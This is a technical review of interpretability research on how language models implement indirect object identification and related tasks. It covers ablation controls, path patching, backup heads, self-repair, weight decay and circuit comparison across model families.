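Removing the candidate heads may have a large effect only because the model depends on the layers they are in. A matched-random control tests this by removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. If that does as much damage, the large effect is not evidence that the candidates have a special role.

One random set isn't enough of a baseline for an ablation. In OLMo, ablating Xu's five S-inhibition candidates lowered top-1 accuracy on IOI by 32 percentage points. Ablating the first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the candidates' advantage as essentially infinite. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points (standard deviation 9.3), which made the candidates' effect 4.8 times the random average.

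Ratios can also mislead when the random effect is close to zero. OLMoE's name-mover candidates did 34 times as much damage as random heads, while Pythia's S-inhibition candidates did only 7.4 times as much. But relative to the variation among random sets, Pythia's candidates stand out slightly more, at 3.9 standard deviations from the random average compared with 3.4 for OLMoE's. Ten random sets are still few, because even if the candidates do more damage than all ten, an eleventh random set would have a 1 in 11 chance of doing the same.

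The random-head control is weakest in the first layers. When Xu looked for the heads that let OLMo continue sequences such as days of the week, all five candidates were in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, ablating random sets on the same task did anything from lowering accuracy by 73 points to raising it by 1. Later layers depend on the output of first-layer heads, so removing almost any of these heads can be destructive, which makes a real candidate hard to distinguish from a random one.

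This also affects the search for the IOI circuit, because two of GPT-2 small's three duplicate-token heads are in its first layer. Patching such heads from a matched sentence is a better test than ablating them, because it leaves their other functions intact.

### Checking connections and repeating the test

A model could have heads in every role without those heads forming the same circuit. To check the connections, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to calculate a score for each of three steps, working backwards from the answer:

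1. How much of all heads' direct effect on the logits comes from name-mover and copy-suppression heads?
2. How much of all heads' effect on the name-movers comes from S-inhibition heads?
3. How much of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the absolute values of all earlier heads' effects on the logit difference through the name-movers add up to 2.0, and that the S-inhibition heads contribute 1.3 of this. The score for the second step is then 65%. A high score means that heads with recognised roles have most of the influence on a step, though some of them may lower the logit difference.

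Finally, the researcher repeats the test on inputs not used in the search. These can simply use new names, but new sentence templates are a harder test. Franco and others, cited by Makou and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families.

They also recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, because their own repeated searches on the same kind of input returned different connections that did the same job. If such a comparison finds no difference, the write-up should include the smallest difference the comparison could have detected. Theirs could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller differences may exist.

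### The same roles in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters and twice as many layers as GPT-2 small. The model preferred the correct name on all 1,000 of their sentences. They closely followed the original path-patching procedure. Patching to the logits revealed name-movers in the later layers. Patching to the queries of those heads revealed three S-inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, and patching to the values of the S-inhibition heads led to induction and duplicate-token heads. The heads' roles and connections therefore matched those in GPT-2 small.

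Unlike the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the correct answer's score, the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the wrong answer's score. It is the most important single head for the logit difference. The heads that control it are mostly different from those that control the ordinary name-movers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have the capacity to control the two kinds of head separately.

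They then used the circuit to predict what would happen on another task. Each prompt describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the name-movers no useful signal.

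The explanation from GPT-2 small predicts that the name-movers will attend less to the wrong colours if the S-inhibition heads attend to those colours. Merullo and colleagues made the three S-inhibition heads and the negative name-mover attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. Intervening on the S-inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had in effect told the model which answers were wrong. The better evidence is that the name-movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as predicted. That prediction was based on a connection that Wang and colleagues had found in the smaller model, and it held in the larger model on a task that they had not used to find or test the circuit. The two tasks' circuits also need not have overlapped, since a circuit for choosing a later year shared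 only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit. However, both models belong to the GPT-2 family, and the larger is only about three times the size of the smaller.

### The IOI algorithm in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues covered a wider range, following Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens and testing the IOI algorithm in sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, they tested every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and in the others they tested about a third of such checkpoints.

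Individual heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that function, and the model's performance hardly changed. A researcher who compared only head numbers would have concluded that the mechanism had changed partway through training.

The three path scores changed much less. They were generally above 50% at all sizes, and the score for the final step, which covers name-mover and copy-suppression heads, was above 70%. Name-movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads appeared in every model's circuit, although larger models used more heads in total.

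This is good evidence that the broad algorithm recurs in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the models' mechanisms could still differ. A score just above 50% means nearly half of the influence on a step could come from heads with no recognised role. The tests for induction and duplicate-token heads are also lenient, since a head needs only an above-average score to pass. Applying the same tests to a task that doesn't require this algorithm would show how high the scores can get by chance. The IOI dataset contained only 70 sentences, and all the models shared an architecture and training data.

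Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits of other Pythia models. Induction heads supply much the same information, so a model can detect the repeated name without duplicate-token heads. Whether the circuits match therefore depends on the level of description, since the models all detect the repeated name but don't all have the same roles.

In the other case, copy-suppression heads lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small but help the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already likely answers when the signal reaches these heads, which then suppress the name that appears more often. In both families the heads suppress a word they attend to, but this has opposite effects on the task. Removing them from a Pythia model to improve its performance, based on results from GPT-2 small, would make it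 worse.

The helpful head in GPT-2 medium behaves similarly. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the change was due to size, but Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small. Differences in training or architecture could be the cause instead.

### Toy models can find a shorter route

Toy models suggest that the IOI task doesn't force every network towards one algorithm. If it did, a match between two models would be unsurprising. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers without MLP layers on a symbolic version of the task. Each input contains two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, and the model must then give the name that was not repeated. With six possible names, there are only 60 different inputs.

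A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the input but could not choose between them. Adding a second head to the same layer brought accuracy to 100%. The output of one head lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and that of the other lay closest to the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding them cancels the wrong name:

(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct

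The separation wasn't perfect, as the second head also contributed somewhat to the sum. The calculation takes place within a single layer, so no head can find the repeated name and pass on information that keeps a later head from attending to it. GPT-2 small depends on that kind of sequence. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. In that model, the second head did use information from the first, mainly to determine where it attended, so the architecture affected the mechanism even on this tiny task.

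Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be more complicated because those models have to do many tasks at once. Another reason may be that the toy model's inputs are artificial. The names always occupy the same positions, so the model can rely on position in a way it couldn't with varied English sentences. Training also covered all 60 inputs, so none were left to test whether the solution generalises. A toy model trained only on IOI is therefore a poor substitute for a small pretrained model for predicting what a larger language model does. It is more useful as a known alternative that a good test for the GPT-2 circuit should reject.

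### Different heads matter in different families

The evidence so far comes from models within a family or toy models trained for a single purpose. Xu's 12-cell study instead compares three pretrained models from different pipelines. Pythia and OLMo are conventional models trained on different data, while OLMoE shares OLMo's data but has a mixture-of-experts design. Xu tested each model on four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a later year, continuing a sequence and recalling who lives in which city.

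For each of the 12 combinations of task and model, Xu ablated several candidate groups to find the one that mattered most. The table gives the IOI results as changes in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points. Brackets give the average and standard deviation for ten matched-random sets, where Xu reports them.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
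| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Ablating previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia, while in OLMo it was S-inhibition heads and in OLMoE it was name-movers. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name did no harm. Xu concludes that these heads correlate with the behaviour but don't cause it, and that the answer is already present by the time they act.

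Xu reports that across all four tasks, no two of the 12 cells share the same main group at a similar strength, but one pair comes close enough to put this in doubt. On the task about cities, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79% in OLMo and by 38 points from 91% in OLMoE, so each model lost about 41% of its original accuracy.

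Xu also notes that previous-token heads ranked first in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, and proposes that mixture-of-experts models build other skills on top of them. This hypothesis is based on one such model, and on one of the three tasks the margin was small, with a loss of 6.0 points for previous-token heads and 4.6 for the task-specific heads.

### Why the two bodies of work disagree

Much of the disagreement must come from the methods, not just the choice of models. Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia, but Pythia 1B lies within the range they tested, and the two accounts of that model still look very different.

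Path patching to the logits measures a head's direct effect on the answer while holding the other heads fixed. Group ablation measures the total effect, including any changes the ablation causes in the rest of the network. If other heads can replace a name-mover, its direct effect may be large and its total effect small. GPT-2 small shows this pattern, since ablating its regular name-movers reduces performance only slightly. By Xu's criterion, the name-movers in the original IOI circuit might count as mere correlates.

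Another of Xu's results suggests that something similar happens in Pythia 1B. Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, but removing them together with the name-mover candidates lowered it by 53. The logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had a slightly higher logit than the right one. The name-mover candidates seem to contribute after all, but their effect shows only when the S-inhibition candidates are removed too.

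By contrast, early heads may have little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because many later heads depend on them. Pythia's previous-token heads, in layers 1 to 7, could therefore come first under ablation and last when path patching works backwards from the answer. In GPT-2 small, such heads feed the induction heads. Ablating the induction heads in Pythia 1B caused a drop of only 1 point, so the signal probably takes another route in that model. Xu did not test duplicate-token heads on IOI, so we can't rule them out as part of that route.

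The choice of measure also affects how similar the models look. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition candidates left top-1 accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference, the margin by which the model favors the right name, from 3.95 to 0.95. With this result included, heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three models, so the models look more alike than they do in the table.

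Top-1 accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the choice between names. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads raised it by 26 points, perhaps because the model produced fewer function words and punctuation marks. Pythia's loss of 82 points could mean that the model confused the names or that it stopped expecting a name. Xu gives neither a logit difference nor a ten-set control for that ablation, although its effect is the largest in the IOI table.

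The papers also define the roles differently. Tigges and colleagues combine name-movers and copy-suppression heads in one score, so a result above 70% doesn't show how much the name-movers contribute in Pythia 1B. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition candidates as lowering the score of the repeated name, which could equally describe copy-suppression heads. The names that two papers give their heads therefore may not show whether the heads are similar.

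Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. Using the same test and measure, Xu found that removing previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but slightly improved OLMo's. Redundancy could explain part of this difference, and so could chance, because each model comes from a single training run. Xu's six small models used different heads after retraining, and nobody knows whether retraining Pythia 1B would also change which role matters most.

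Path patching in OLMo 1B, scored by logit difference, would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads that attend to "John" act mainly through the queries of the name-mover heads, OLMo shares that connection with GPT-2 small despite the different ablation results. If they act mainly on the logits directly, OLMo suppresses the repeated name through a different path.

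## When components are duplicated or spread out at scale

Ablating a head in a large model may change almost nothing even if the model uses that head. The head may have an exact copy that does the same job on every input, or a backup that starts working only after the ablation. It may be one of many heads that each do a small part of the job. Or the model may have a second route to the answer that uses different information, as when induction heads and duplicate-token heads both detect the repeated name in the IOI task.

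A single head in a small model could correspond to any of these arrangements in a larger one. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove several components together.

### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads A and B each write a signal of strength 1 in favour of "Mary". A later MLP layer turns the total into a logit difference but ignores anything above 1:

logit difference = 3 × min(A + B, 1)

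In the intact model the total is 2 and the logit difference is 3. Removing either head leaves a total of 1, and the logit difference is still 3. Removing both reduces the logit difference to 0. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would leave both out of the circuit, although the behaviour depends on them entirely. The interaction between the heads, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is 3 − (0 + 0) = 3.

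Without the cap at 1, if each head added 1.5 directly to the logit difference, removing one would halve it. The model would still prefer "Mary", so accuracy would not change. Removing a copy can therefore clearly reduce the logit difference without affecting accuracy.

The table applies the same formula to all four arrangements. The backup head writes nothing until A is removed. When the job is divided, ten heads each write 0.1.

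| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A with backup B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job divided among ten heads | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Two routes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Removing both heads together shows whether they divide the job, because in that case performance drops by exactly the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Removing head A while holding head B at its normal output distinguishes copies from backups. Performance holds up if B is a copy, which was already doing the job, but falls if B is a backup, which has to change its output to take over.

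Copies of a component and separate routes give all the same measurements, so telling them apart requires an intervention further upstream. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, previous-token heads feed the induction route but not the duplicate-token heads. Removing the previous-token heads should therefore disable the induction route but leave the duplicate-token heads working, whereas removing a signal that two copies both read would disable both copies.

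It is hard to know which heads to remove together, because a model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia-6.9B, has about 524,000 pairs of heads and 178 million sets of three.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching all these combinations by starting from heads already known to matter. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the known heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the example above, B's effect would grow from 0 to 3, and this increase equals its interaction with A.

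They also prove that some such procedure is necessary. A completely idle backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads had an effect 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. This ratio would be 1 if each head did a separate part of the job and infinite if the heads were perfect copies.

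The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Some other heads still ranked near the top, which lowered the ranking's average precision to 0.56 out of 1.

Two further tests make this convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that did similar damage to the name-movers when removed, at a similar depth. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers brought the figure down to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers rather than to damage in general. When they removed the name-movers but held the recovered heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, as it should if those heads are backups.

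The method was also tested on eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, where adding the heads it selected made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, because the selected heads weren't checked against a list of known backup heads.

In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, which recalls a code word, removing the four main heads together reduced accuracy 1.9 times as much as the four single removals added up, the same ratio as in GPT-2 small. But each of these heads already gives the code word 14% to 27% of its attention in the intact model, so they look more like overlapping copies than backups. Part of the excess could also come from measuring accuracy, because a model can lose much of its margin before its answer changes.

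### Self-repair in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly added to the answer's logit, ablated one attention layer, and measured again. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed.

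McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer harmed the model's output less than losing that layer's direct contribution alone should have. They expected at least as much harm, because removing a layer also changes the input to later layers. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop spare ones.

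Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in models as large as Llama-7B. They define:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually partial, and it varied greatly from token to token even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches will still find most of the important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, but that borderline heads may be wrongly included or left out.

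They also question whether name-movers and backup name-movers are different kinds of head. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. The same heads also began to move names on IOI sentences when the researchers gave them the activations that the ordinary name-movers read. A backup may therefore be a name-mover in a later layer that usually does nothing because an earlier head has already moved the name. If so, two models could run the same algorithm but differ in which heads act first.

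Repair may not extend to every role. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have it.

### Repair without a spare part

Some self-repair involves no component taking over the job. Before a transformer converts its final vector into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

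change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda found, using a rough measure, that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They also tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

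Apparent repair can also come from a later component that normally works against the head. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes most of what triggers the subtraction, so the logit could fall by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

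A small ablation effect in a larger model is not enough to show that the model has gained spare heads. Freezing the LayerNorm divisor rules out rescaling as the explanation. Measuring each later component's contribution before and after the ablation shows whether any of them replaced the ablated component's function or only stopped counteracting its output.

### Why weight decay can favour duplication

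*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives one reason why training might produce duplicates. Weight decay, a common training method, continually shrinks a network's weights. In effect, it penalises the sum of their squares, called the squared norm.

Suppose a network has n parts that can each do the same job, with strengths a₁ to aₙ. The network gives the correct answer reliably only if the strengths add up to a fixed margin, δ. If each part has its own weights, the squared norm of the weights is roughly a₁² + … + aₙ².

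With a margin of 1, a single part costs 1² = 1. Two equal parts cost 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten cost 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, a tenth as much as one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the general rule:

δ² = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² ≤ n × (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

The cost is therefore at least δ²/n, and it reaches that minimum only when all the parts are equally strong.

The parts can differ in usefulness. If each unit of strength aᵢ in part i adds ψᵢ to the margin, the solution that reaches a margin of δ with the smallest sum of squared strengths makes aᵢ proportional to ψᵢ, so every useful part gets a share. That smallest sum is δ² divided by the sum of the ψᵢ².

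Schiffman applies this to addition modulo 53, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. A network can do this with rotations at any of 26 frequencies, and one is enough. Schiffman's formula for the usefulness of frequency k is ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/53). The squares of these values add up to 39.75, and the largest square is about 3.99, so using all 26 frequencies takes about a tenth of the resources needed to use only the best one.

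Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on this task. All three answered every test question correctly by epoch 800, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. With weight decay left on until epoch 20,000, their cores (the small subspaces that carry the computation) grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number Schiffman had to remove before accuracy fell to chance increased. At epoch 2,000, for instance, about 10 dimensions were enough to do the task, but Schiffman had to remove 18 to disrupt it. The number of frequencies in use also rose towards 26.

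The best evidence that weight decay caused the growth comes from a comparison that began at epoch 900. Schiffman copied each network and turned off weight decay in one of the copies, leaving the other training settings the same. The cores without weight decay stayed compact.

The same argument less clearly explains duplicate heads in language models. One reason is that it requires the parts to have nearly separate weights. If the weights overlap, the parts' penalties no longer simply add up, and the benefit of duplication shrinks.

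Second, a part's strength has to be proportional to its weights. This isn't true of an attention head, which multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. In the simplest version, with one number for each matrix, the head's strength is u × v. For a given strength a, the weight decay penalty u² + v² is smallest when u = v = √a, where it equals 2a. Ten heads with a tenth of the strength each have the same total penalty as one head, so weight decay would favour neither arrangement.

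Third, the derivation assumes the network has almost no errors left to correct, so that weight decay dominates training, but a language model always has errors left to reduce.

Still, large models show a similar gap between what is sufficient and what is necessary. Schiffman extracted IOI cores from six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at two positions: the repeated name and the final word. In total, 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to preserve the behaviour, but it failed only after 16 to 143 were removed.

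Removing the core at one position left five of the models with scores between 0.72 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Removing the cores at both positions brought every model to 0.55 or lower. Schiffman suggests that growth like that in the addition networks may explain the gap, but backups or separate routes could also produce it. Tracking a language model's cores through training, with and without weight decay, would help show which explanation is right.

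### Do circuits grow with the model?

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to have larger circuits. They counted the attention heads and MLP layers in each circuit and averaged the count over training. Across models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, circuit size correlated with model size at 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for choosing a later year and 0.6 for choosing the right pronoun.

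These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia has only six sizes in that range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for the task of choosing a later year exceeds that. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little. Larger models also have more heads, so a circuit could gain components while becoming a smaller share of the model.

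*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than model size. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. For each model, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table gives the number of heads removed. The factual recall results cover only facts that every model in the family could recall.

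| Model | Heads sharing each set of keys and values | Induction | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that sharing keys and values concentrates a circuit in a few heads. If so, some large models could be easier to analyse than smaller ones with a different design.

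### Testing the shared-key explanation

The counts for the two families don't measure the same thing. Venkatesh notes that ablating one shared key-value head silences every query head that reads from it. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is seven heads. If the induction ablations worked this way, six removals could have silenced as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. They could also have silenced only seven, if all six removed heads shared one key-value head. This is realistic because the five highest-ranked IOI heads in each Qwen model all share one. Silencing individual query heads in Qwen, without changing the shared values, would give a fairer comparison.

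In the two larger Qwen models, the same first-layer group is the most important one for both IOI and factual recall. Finding the recipient of a drink and recalling the capital of France have little in common, so the group's apparent importance may come from the general damage that removing first-layer heads often causes.

In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing all 16 first-layer heads severely damaged general ability, raising the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Venkatesh's control for IOI removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out similar general damage from removing first-layer heads. A better control would remove the other first-layer groups and measure the loss on ordinary text each time. This objection is weaker for induction, because the Qwen heads with the strongest induction attention are in the middle and later layers.

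Training could also explain the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their data, tokenizers and training methods. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) show that data can affect induction heads. They retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, deleting or repeating up to 10% of the training samples, the ones that most influenced these heads. Deletion slowed the heads' formation and repetition sped it up. But the heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so the experiment shows an effect on when the heads form, not on how many a model ends up with.

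The sharing explanation has weak support. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model in which all heads in a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in the same layer. However, they identified the heads only by their attention patterns and did not train a matching model without the shared vector. Concentrating heads in one layer is also different from needing fewer heads. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values, then remove query heads one at a time in both.

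### Three induction heads or twenty-eight?

Xu counted only 3 to 11 induction heads in models from 124 million parameters to OLMoE's 7 billion. Two of the models are Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, which don't share keys and values between heads. Xu found 3 induction heads in Pythia 1B, while the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B needs 22 removals on Venkatesh's count. A difference in definitions, but not in architecture, can explain this gap.

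Xu's count of 3 induction heads in Pythia 1B depends on the 50-fold attention cut-off. Pythia 410M has 11 at that cut-off, but Pythia 1B also has 11 if its cut-off is lowered to 10-fold. The heads are also not equivalent units, because Pythia 1B has 128 wide heads and Pythia 410M has 384 narrower ones.

The two studies also measure damage differently. Xu uses top-1 accuracy, whereas Venkatesh uses the loss on the correct token, which keeps rising as that token becomes less likely.

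Suppose an ablation lowers the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, and another token now has a probability of 0.1. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, rises from 0.7 to 3.0. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model has lost 23% of its advantage over guessing. A researcher who stops ablating heads when accuracy reaches zero will therefore count far fewer heads than one who continues until 80% of this advantage is gone.

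Xu's accuracy figures were also very low before ablation, at 4.05% for Pythia 1B, which makes them unstable. Removing 11 random heads from the same layers as the induction heads left accuracy between 0.65% and 36%, depending on which heads were removed. Neither 3 nor 22 is the true size of the induction circuit. Comparing models requires the same cut-off, unit of ablation and measure of damage.

### What a claim of correspondence should predict

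Researchers who claim that a larger model shares GPT-2 small's IOI mechanism should treat name-movers and their backups as one role. They could predict that removing the whole group will eliminate at least 80% of the logit difference, that no single head will account for more than 30%, and that removing random groups of heads from the same layers will do much less damage. They should also specify what kind of redundancy they expect. If the larger model has backups like those in GPT-2 small, removing the heads that normally move the name should make other name-copying heads contribute more. Holding these backups at their normal outputs during the removal should break the behaviour.

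If the behaviour survives the joint removal, the researcher may have missed some members of the group, or the model may have another way to produce the behaviour. Searching again is reasonable, but the researcher should set the number of search rounds in advance, as part of the prediction.

How much the duplicates matter depends on whether the researcher wants to steer the large model or remove a behaviour from it. In Schiffman's six models, reversing the IOI core at either position was enough to invert the answer, but disabling the behaviour usually required removing the cores at both positions. A researcher who wants to steer a large model may therefore need to find only one sufficient part, and a small model can suggest what to look for. To remove a behaviour, the researcher has to find every copy, backup and alternative route, and could stop too early if guided by a small model that has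 fewer of them.

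## Comparing two mechanisms without matching their parts one by one

A search for matching attention heads can miss a shared mechanism if the larger model splits one head's function among several heads or stores the same signal in different coordinates. Researchers can instead compare properties that these differences don't affect.

Engineers can compare linear systems, such as electronic filters, without matching their parts. They describe a filter's internal state as a list of numbers that a matrix updates at each step. Rewriting the state in new coordinates changes the matrix's entries but not its eigenvalues, which determine how fast a signal fades and whether it oscillates. Engineers can also discard any part of the state that the input never affects, or that never affects the output. This leaves the smallest system with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the choice of coordinates.

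Two methods apply similar ideas to transformers. Schiffman extracts the small subspace that carries a task, called the core, and compares cores between models. Sun and Toneva test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first working out what it is. In work on toy networks, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* suggests that networks may share the shape of their representations, not just individual features.

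### How Algorithmic Core Extraction works

Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) starts with one layer, a set of prompts and a score to explain, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". For each prompt, the researcher records the layer's activations and the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. Let H be the matrix of activations, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted, and let J be the matrix of gradients. The extraction then takes two steps:

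1. Multiply H by the transpose of J and compute the singular value decomposition, H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ, which sorts the patterns in the product by strength.
2. Take the first r columns of U and convert them back into directions in the layer. The core is the space that Hᵀ Uᵣ spans.

In the simplest case, where the directions vary independently and affect the score separately, ACE amounts to multiplying how much the activations vary along each direction by how sensitive the score is to that direction. Suppose the variation is 10 along direction 1, 2 along direction 2 and 0.1 along direction 3, and the sensitivities are 0.1, 3 and 5. The products are 1, 6 and 0.5, so ACE ranks direction 2 first. A method based only on variation, such as principal component analysis (PCA), would choose direction 1, and one based only on gradients would choose direction 3.

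Three interventions then test the core. If a prompt's activations lie 3 units from the average along a one-dimensional core, keeping the core preserves those 3 units and sets everything else to its average, which tests whether the core is sufficient. Removing the core sets the 3 to 0, which tests whether the core is necessary. Flipping it turns the 3 into −3, which shows whether the core controls which answer the model gives.

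The singular values alone can determine the size of the core if they drop sharply after the first few. They do in the first two experiments below, but not in the IOI task, where Schiffman used the interventions to choose the size. For that task, only results on new prompts are an independent test.

### Same information, different directions

Schiffman's simplest models are one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations. They learn to predict the next token in a sequence built from four possible tokens, arranged in a ring. Each token repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in the ring. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and random guessing gives 25%.

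Three models with different random starting weights each had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy unchanged at 74.8%, and removing it lowered accuracy to between 24% and 26%. The cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. Their overlap was about 0.03, on a scale where identical spaces score 1. Two random three-dimensional spaces would average 3/64, or 0.047, so the cores overlapped no more than expected by chance.

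Canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of coordinates in one core that correlate with combinations in the other across the same inputs. For each pair of cores, the three resulting correlations averaged about 0.98, so the models held nearly the same information in different directions.

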